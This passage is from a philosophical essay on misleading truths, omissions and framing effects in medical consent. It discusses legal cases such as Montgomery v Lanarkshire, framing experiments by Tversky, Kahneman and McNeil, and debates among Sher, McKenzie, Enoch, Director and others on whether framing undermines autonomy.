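Lies and misleading truths seem to differ in one way that bears on the target's agency. An alert listener can notice that a misleading truth doesn't answer her question. The seller who heard "We have only ever developed residential property before" could have pointed this out and asked again, whereas asking again after a flat lie would only have produced another lie. So the misleading truth leaves her slightly better placed to find out. In practice this hardly helped the sellers in the experiment, 92% of whom missed the buyer's real plan. Asking again also helps only if the speaker will then answer honestly, which George presumably would not.

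In the murder example, the intent to kill might make the difference between lying and misleading too small to notice, but that difference could still matter when little else is at stake. The experiments suggest that it matters a good deal to speakers, who gave up a better chance of a dollar to avoid lying, and very little to the people they misled. The misled people's reaction seems the better guide to what paltering does to a person, since their decisions are in question, though they may resent the speaker's motives rather than any loss of control.

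### Half-truths and silence in law

Courts distinguish kinds of withholding that everyday speech treats as the same. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the United States Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored oil for customers. The subsidiary stored large quantities of a high-sulphur oil, and a new international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened the market for it. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that the company should have warned shareholders of this threat, because federal rules require companies to report known trends of this kind.

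The Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not breach the anti-fraud rule Moab had relied on, even if the company had a duty to speak. That rule forbids leaving out facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading, so an omission breaches it only if it distorts something the company said. Justice Sonia Sotomayor likened pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake. If he tells them that he had dessert, he has told a half-truth, which the rule does cover.

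By this test, the surgeon who describes the benefits of an operation and the risk of death, but leaves out the lasting pain, does more than stay silent, because listing some serious risks implies that there are no others of the same importance. A surgeon who handed over the consent form without mentioning any risks would be closer to the first child.

British law deals with the silent surgeon on different grounds. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the United Kingdom Supreme Court heard the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician didn't tell her that diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders sticking during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't consider to be in their interests. The baby's shoulders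 did stick, and he was born with severe disabilities.

The obstetrician reasoned much as Anna does. She believed that a vaginal birth was the better choice, knew a fact that patients would count against it, and kept quiet because she thought they would give it too much weight. The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of risks that matter to them, and of reasonable alternatives. A doctor may withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, but not merely to stop her making a choice that the doctor thinks is bad for her. The patient does not have to ask first. The judges thought it unreal to expect questions from someone who may not know that there is anything to ask about. Breakey gives the same answer to those who say that Bob should have looked further.

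The rulings don't conflict. The American court interpreted a rule about misleading statements and decided that breaking a duty to speak isn't the same as misleading someone. The British court decided what a careful doctor must disclose, and Montgomery could win without showing that anyone had misled her.

### What a listener is entitled to expect

Breakey regards doctors as an ambiguous case, because a patient might see her doctor as an advocate for the best treatment or as someone who must tell her whatever she would want to know. *Montgomery* also settles this question for British patients, who are now entitled to expect this disclosure.

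The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that withholding information can be deception only if the other person has roughly this kind of entitlement to it. Cohen quotes Carson's three grounds for the entitlement (a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation) and uses them to argue that an apparent case of kind deception isn't deception. Nicole's neighbour Isaac has had a stroke and feels useless. She needs a shelf and would rather buy one, but she asks him to make it because he is proud of his carpentry. He thinks she has come for help, when her main purpose is to help him. Cohen concludes that she hasn't deceived him, because neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives. He adds that a general duty to reveal one's intentions would destroy people's privacy.

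A listener's expectation of being told something counts only if it is reasonable. Breakey mentions a listener who can't tell science from pseudoscience and feels manipulated because scientists never discuss what he considers the obvious evidence. He sincerely expects them to discuss it, but he isn't entitled to that. What a listener is entitled to also depends on what she is trying to find out. During the Second World War, an official wrote up the British War Cabinet's rambling discussions as orderly minutes, and quietly corrected a general who said China when he meant Russia. Cohen denies that this was deception, because readers wanted to know what the speakers meant. A linguist studying how generals talk under stress would have had reason to complain, because she would have wanted their actual words.

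Entitlement can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a patient assumes that all surgeons hide the risks, and so learns nothing from her surgeon's silence about pain. The surgeon has broken a duty to her, but she has no false belief, so the surgeon hasn't deceived her. The same is true of a patient who never thinks about pain. Silence deceives only if the listener takes it as a sign that there is nothing more to tell and the speaker intends her to. Whether the speaker or the listener is responsible for the mistake then depends on the listener's entitlement. Senders in the laboratory games about disclosure profited from receivers who trusted silence too much. But everyone knew the rules allowed silence, so by Carson's test the senders exploited a mistake without deceiving anyone.

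A doctor's legal duty to disclose a fact can affect a patient's agency by changing whether she keeps looking for information. A defender of the strict view could deny this on the grounds that the patient's thoughts are the same whether or not she is entitled to the missing fact. But a patient who is entitled to a full account has good reason to stop searching once her doctor has finished explaining, and a doctor who leaves out the pain is relying on her to stop. A shopper who knows that dealers praise their own cars has no such reason, and will probably read a few reviews.

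Anna could easily avoid misleading Bob by telling him that she is giving only the case for her side. She wouldn't have to recite every fact she knows. But he might then find her less persuasive, which is presumably why she doesn't tell him.

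## Whether framing exploits a weakness or gives information

A patient gets the same fact whether her surgeon says that 90 people in 100 survive an operation or that 10 die. If the wording changes her decision, she may have made a mistake that the surgeon can exploit, or she may have learned something from the surgeon's choice of words beyond the figure itself. Psychologists have defended both explanations, which lead to different conclusions about whether framing circumvents her agency.

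### Cancer treatments and an imaginary disease

In the best-known medical experiment on framing, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people lived after each treatment, and others read how many died. One version said that of 100 people having surgery, "90 live through the post-operative period", and the other that "10 die during surgery or the post-operative period" (wording reprinted in Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*). The table gives the rest of the figures.

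| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation | Respondents who chose radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, one year and five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 | 18% |
| Dead after treatment, one year and five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 | 44% |

Neither treatment is obviously better, since surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. The wording affected experienced physicians and statistically trained students as much as it affected patients. Tversky and Kahneman think radiation's main advantage, that nobody dies during treatment, seems larger when described as a fall in deaths from 10% to zero than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%.

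*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) contains a famous example. Students at two universities imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble.

| Version (respondents) | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose certain | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving none | 72% | 28% |
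| Deaths (155) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

In 2014 the Many Labs project gave the disease problem to about 6,000 people and found a shift in the same direction, roughly half as large as the original.

The two versions may not be perfectly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. The cancer figures are less ambiguous, because the share of patients alive after five years determines the share who have died.

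### Framing as a flaw in how people choose

Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described, a principle they call "invariance". If she would see on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even when she doesn't reflect. They say the principle is so basic that most theories of rational choice assume it without stating it.

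Their explanation of why people violate it is called prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value someone places on saving a number of lives is the square root of that number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 to her, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so she prefers the certain programme. If she thinks in terms of deaths and uses the same rule, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so she prefers the gamble. In the full theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains and people misjudge the weight of probabilities, but the diminishing effect of each additional gain or loss is enough to reverse her choice.

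Tversky and Kahneman compare a person whose choice changes with the framing to a traveller who looks at two mountains from different places and finds that a different one looks taller each time. At least one impression must be wrong. They add that people are normally unaware of other possible frames and would want their preferences not to depend on the frame. But they don't conclude that such choices are always irrational, since it takes effort to examine a problem under every description.

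If this is the right explanation, a surgeon who chooses "90 survive" for its effect relies on a defect in how the patient weighs her options. The strict view might then count the wording as a minor circumvention, because the patient can assess the survival rate but not the extra influence the wording gives it.

### What a listener can learn from the wording

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie think this explanation overlooks the speaker. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true exactly when the other is, and still give a listener different information. This is because people don't choose between such descriptions at random. For example, someone who calls a cup "half-empty" has often seen it full.

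In one of their experiments, each participant poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter then asked for either a half-full cup or a half-empty one. Both cups now fitted both descriptions, but people asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. They had treated the wording as a clue to what the speaker meant.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie explain in two steps how framing can give information. Speakers tend to describe something by whichever proportion is above a reference point, such as the usual or previous level. Listeners then infer the reference point from the description. Someone who hears that minced beef is "75% lean" may gather that beef is usually fattier, while "25% fat" suggests that it is usually leaner. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the more common explanation,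 that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat".

Sher and McKenzie prove that a listener should draw such inferences if speakers choose their words in this way. Suppose surgeons give the survival rate 80% of the time when an operation is safer than most, 40% of the time when it isn't, and the death rate otherwise. The wording is then evidence about how safe the operation is. A patient who initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely should raise her estimate of the chance that her operation is safer than most to 67% if she hears the survival rate (80 ÷ 120), and lower it to 25% if she hears the death rate (20 ÷ 80).

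A patient can learn more from "90 survive" than from "10 die", or the reverse, even though the two statements have exactly the same implications. They would be equally informative if a scientist could put the bare fact into her head. But she knows it only because someone told her, and "the surgeon said that 90 survive" does not have the same implications as "the surgeon said that 10 die".

Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers stopped choosing frames according to reference points, and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from different frames. The change in listeners is hard to explain if they respond only to pleasant or unpleasant words, since the words are the same whether or not the speaker is competing with them.

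The information explanation doesn't cover every case. Sher and McKenzie say that the evidence for it is strong when someone describes a single proportion, but that its role in choices between risks, like the disease problem, is less clear. The cancer experiment is also hard to explain this way. The word "live" made surgery more attractive relative to radiation, even though respondents read about both treatments in the same kind of wording, so the word would seem to imply the same things about both.

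*Rational Choice in Context* (Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) offers another defense of people whose choices change with the wording. Such a change shows a mistake only if the person has a complete ranking of the options. A cancer patient may have no settled view of how much early risk to accept for a better chance of living five years. If so, she makes no mistake by choosing surgery under one description and radiation under the other. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) also disputes the claim that people want their preferences not to depend on framing. Participants in recent studies often saw nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and hearing arguments on both sides hardly changed their minds.

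This defence does less than the argument about information to show that framing respects the patient's agency. If she has no settled preference and the wording decides her choice, she hasn't made an error, but the surgeon has still considerably influenced a choice that her own values left open.

### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar argument about nudges in general in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. He therefore disagrees both with critics who say that nudges threaten autonomy by bypassing reasoning and with defenders who reply that such bypassing is inevitable. On his view, refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy by denying them good reasons.

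Defaults are the easiest example of framing that may give information. *Nudging to donate organs* describes one hypothesis, that people keep a default because they see it as an implicit recommendation from policy-makers, whom they take to be experts. Following expert advice is usually reasonable. The hypothesis would also help explain why telling people about a default so rarely weakens its effect.

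Levy's view is easier to accept when someone really is recommending the option. If a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level because it is healthy, a customer who takes the hint is following sensible advice. But if the manager has sold that shelf to the highest bidder, the salad's position looks the same and gives her no reason to choose it. The psychological mechanism that responds to the position may be working equally well in both cases. So a nudge gives someone a good reason only if the hint is connected to something that matters to her.

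In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, because they often use good rules of thumb and can depart from them. But he worries that a designer who knows this can rely on people's good reasoning to guide them towards the designer's own ends. This is close to Renzo's complaint about manipulation, except that nobody has to reason badly.

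Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, argues that if defences like Levy's show that nudges respect people as rational agents, they also show that some interventions in the brain without consent do so, which their supporters may not want to accept. A defender of framing can avoid relying on such a general claim by pointing out that words have a meaning the patient can question, and that she can reject the advice they convey. A drug that made her more confident in the operation would give her nothing to question, even if her confidence turned out to be justified.

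### The surgeon's choice of words

If a surgeon conveys a recommendation to operate by saying "90 survive", then saying it sincerely is close to testimony, which is telling someone something on one's own authority. The patient learns the survival rate and infers the surgeon's expert opinion, which she may give some weight, just as she would if the surgeon had stated it directly.

An insincere frame is close to deception for the same reason. Suppose 98 people in 100 survive most comparable operations, but only 90 in 100 survive this one. The surgeon says "90 survive" so that the patient will think the operation is relatively safe. This is a misleading truth, like the reply that a faulty car started easily in freezing weather. It also meets Cohen's test for deception if a competent listener would take the words to imply that the operation is safer than most.

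The case is harder if the surgeon sincerely believes that the patient should have the operation even though it is riskier than most. "90 survive" then gives her a correct impression of the surgeon's opinion and possibly an incorrect one of the relative risk. Whether the surgeon misleads her depends on which inference she draws, and the surgeon may not know which one she will draw. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether information about reference points is part of what such sentences mean or something listeners infer from their use. If it is part of the meaning, the surgeon comes closer to stating a falsehood than to hinting at one.

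Even a sincere frame differs from open advice. If the surgeon says "I think you should have the operation", the patient can ask why. If the surgeon only implies this opinion, she may not realise that she has received it, and the surgeon can deny having given it. Whitfield ties manipulation to deniable intentions, and so would have reason to object to implied advice. In Gorin's example, Dr Rasmussin quotes a death rate to put Ms Jackson off her treatment. He conveys his real opinion of the treatment, but does not tell her that he has already made the decision.

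The information explanation also implies only that the wording should have some effect, and people may still give it the wrong weight. Farina and colleagues' participants discounted hand-picked evidence too little, and patients could similarly be right to take a frame as a hint but give it too much weight.

Researchers could test this by having a surgeon tell every patient, "I recommend this operation, and it is riskier than most," and then giving half of them the survival rate and half the death rate. Patients could then learn little more from the wording about the surgeon's opinion or the usual risk. If they still agreed more often after hearing the survival rate, the remaining difference would look like the flaw that Tversky and Kahneman describe. In the original example, the surgeon has made it fairly clear that the patient should accept, so she already knows much of what she could have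 learned from the wording. That makes it less plausible that the surgeon is simply giving her information.

### Whether framing undermines consent

Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that some patients who are vulnerable to framing cannot settle by their consent whether a surgeon may operate. Samuel Director (2024), who disagrees with him in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

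1. A patient agrees to an operation when she hears that 90% survive, but would have refused if she had heard that 10% die.
2. Both descriptions are morally relevant, and neither tells her more about the operation than the other.
3. Her agreement under one description suggests that she has given up her right not to have the operation, while her readiness to refuse under the other suggests that she has kept it.
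4. So her actual choice does not determine whether the surgeon may proceed.

This rests on the thought that the wording of a question is too trivial to decide whether it is permissible to operate on someone. Hanna concludes from this that consent matters less than people think, and that doctors should use frames to steer such patients towards what is medically better.

Director replies that people often consent for trivial reasons. They agree to see friends because they are in a good mood, or go home with someone because of a pleasant smell. He imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. The refusal would be absurd, since she did choose the salad. Director suggests Hanna could instead say that consent is invalid when it depends on something that ought not to matter to the decision. But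 he thinks this would let doctors ignore the choices of any competent adult who was being a little irrational.

The waiter's customer differs somewhat from the patient, because she doesn't know about the steak, whereas the patient already knows the death rate that the other wording would have given her. But the example shows that a choice can be binding even if the person would have chosen differently in slightly different circumstances. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, likewise denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice between frames is enough to invalidate consent.

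Director also argues that framing cannot be deceptive, because each description contains all the information in the other. Sher and McKenzie's work counts against this argument, because two descriptions can contain the same facts about the operation and still give the patient different impressions of its relative safety or of the surgeon's opinion. If the surgeon chooses a description in order to give a false impression, the framing is deceptive even though the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

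Director's argument is stronger when he compares the surgeon to a furniture salesman who says that 90% of his sofas last more than five years. The salesman doesn't add that 10% don't, or that he chose his words for their effect, yet few people would say that the buyer hasn't consented to the sale. Director accepts that doctors owe patients more than salesmen owe buyers, including a duty to act for the patient's benefit. But he thinks a doctor who neglects this duty wrongs the patient without invalidating her consent.

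Eric Chwang takes a middle position in *Consent's Been Framed*. He argues that if ignorance can be a problem for consent to medical treatment, so can framing, but that doctors can solve the problem by removing the framing effect, for instance by giving patients both figures. Director doubts that this works, because whichever figure comes first may have more influence. He also cites Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's view that teaching people about their biases does little to remove them. McNeil and colleagues were more hopeful, and suggested that doctors' and patients' awareness of the bias could reduce it.

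Director seems right about most cases. A patient who hears "90 survive" and every other material fact knows what operation she is agreeing to and how likely it is to kill her, whereas the patient who hears the lie about pain agrees to an operation that the surgeon is not offering. But if the wording gives her a seriously false idea of the risk, her consent may fail for the same reason it would after a lie. Even if her consent is valid, her decision may not have been fully autonomous.

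### Enoch on choosing the right thing for the wrong reason

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) explains how a nudge could reduce someone's autonomy without misleading her or limiting her options. He distinguishes two parts of autonomy, "sovereignty", which is having the final say over what one does, and "non-alienation", which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty but not non-alienation. If he protests but his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to his commitment without having the final say.

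A person who is nudged can still be free to choose otherwise and act in line with her commitments. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes weak-willed about bacon, so the owner of his cafeteria puts the bacon below eye level, and he doesn't take any. He could have taken it without extra difficulty, and leaving it was true to his commitments. Yet Enoch thinks something is missing.

Enoch compares this to archery. An archer who shoots skilfully but hits the target by a fluke hasn't achieved what she would have achieved by hitting it through skill. Similarly, he argues, a person is fully autonomous only if her control explains why her choice fits her commitments. When the bacon is out of sight, a good explanation of why he didn't take it has to mention what the owner did. The nudge has weakened the connection between his control and the result.

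Suppose the operation suits the patient's values, but a fear of dying would have led her to refuse it. The surgeon says "90 survive", and she signs. On Enoch's account, she has made her own decision and it is the right one for her, but she is less than fully autonomous because the surgeon's wording partly explains her choice. He stresses that this is a matter of degree. For example, an employer who gives staff good reasons to save for retirement, but uses a deep voice because it sounds trustworthy, partly persuades them and partly nudges them. A nudge that reduces autonomy is also not always wrong overall.

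Enoch thinks it doesn't matter whether the nudge exploits a flaw, because it can weaken the connection even if the target reasons extremely well. This seems to go too far. If the surgeon had persuaded the patient with an honest argument, a good explanation of her choice would have to mention the argument too. Enoch needs to say why the argument leaves her autonomy intact, and the natural answer is that it works through her own judgment. But a frame that she sensibly takes as advice also works through her judgment, and Enoch allows that someone can choose autonomously after asking experts what they think. So his account supports a convincing conclusion about the patient only once we know how far she was responding to a reason.

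### Whether some frame is unavoidable

The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and every description may influence the patient. Defenders of nudging often conclude that there is nothing wrong with choosing the most helpful one. In a careful version of this defence, Director argues that if both available frames are equally manipulative, that is no reason to prefer either, so the doctor should use the one that is better for the patient. He doesn't claim that framing stops being manipulative because it is unavoidable.

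In a well-known reply, Noggle imagines Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones was going to bump into someone anyway, but that doesn't excuse him.

Director answers that Jones's fault is the harm he does. If Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or in a way that helps, and likewise doctors should not use frames to steer patients into harm. But suppose Jones decides that an overweight stranger would benefit from a walk, and bumps him off the train one stop early. Though the stranger may be healthier for it, he can still reasonably complain that it was not up to Jones how he gets home. A good result therefore makes the act much less serious but doesn't remove the whole objection.

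The crowd makes contact unavoidable, but Jones can still avoid using it to move someone where he wants. Likewise, the surgeon can't avoid choosing words that have an effect, but can avoid choosing them for that effect. Enoch makes a similar point about the cafeteria. The bacon has to go somewhere, and no position is neutral. If the owner puts it on a low shelf for some unrelated reason, it may influence customers just as much, but Enoch thinks it reduces their autonomy less because nobody placed it there to change what they eat. This is easier to accept as a judgment about what the owner does to his customers than about how much control they have.

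The premise that the frames are equally manipulative is also doubtful, because a sincere frame and an insincere one are not equally bad if wording conveys information. There are also other options. A hospital could print both figures in a standard leaflet and vary which comes first, so that no surgeon chose the order to suit a particular patient, though the order might still have some effect. The surgeon could then say, "I think you should have the operation", and give the reasons, so that the patient could question the recommendation.
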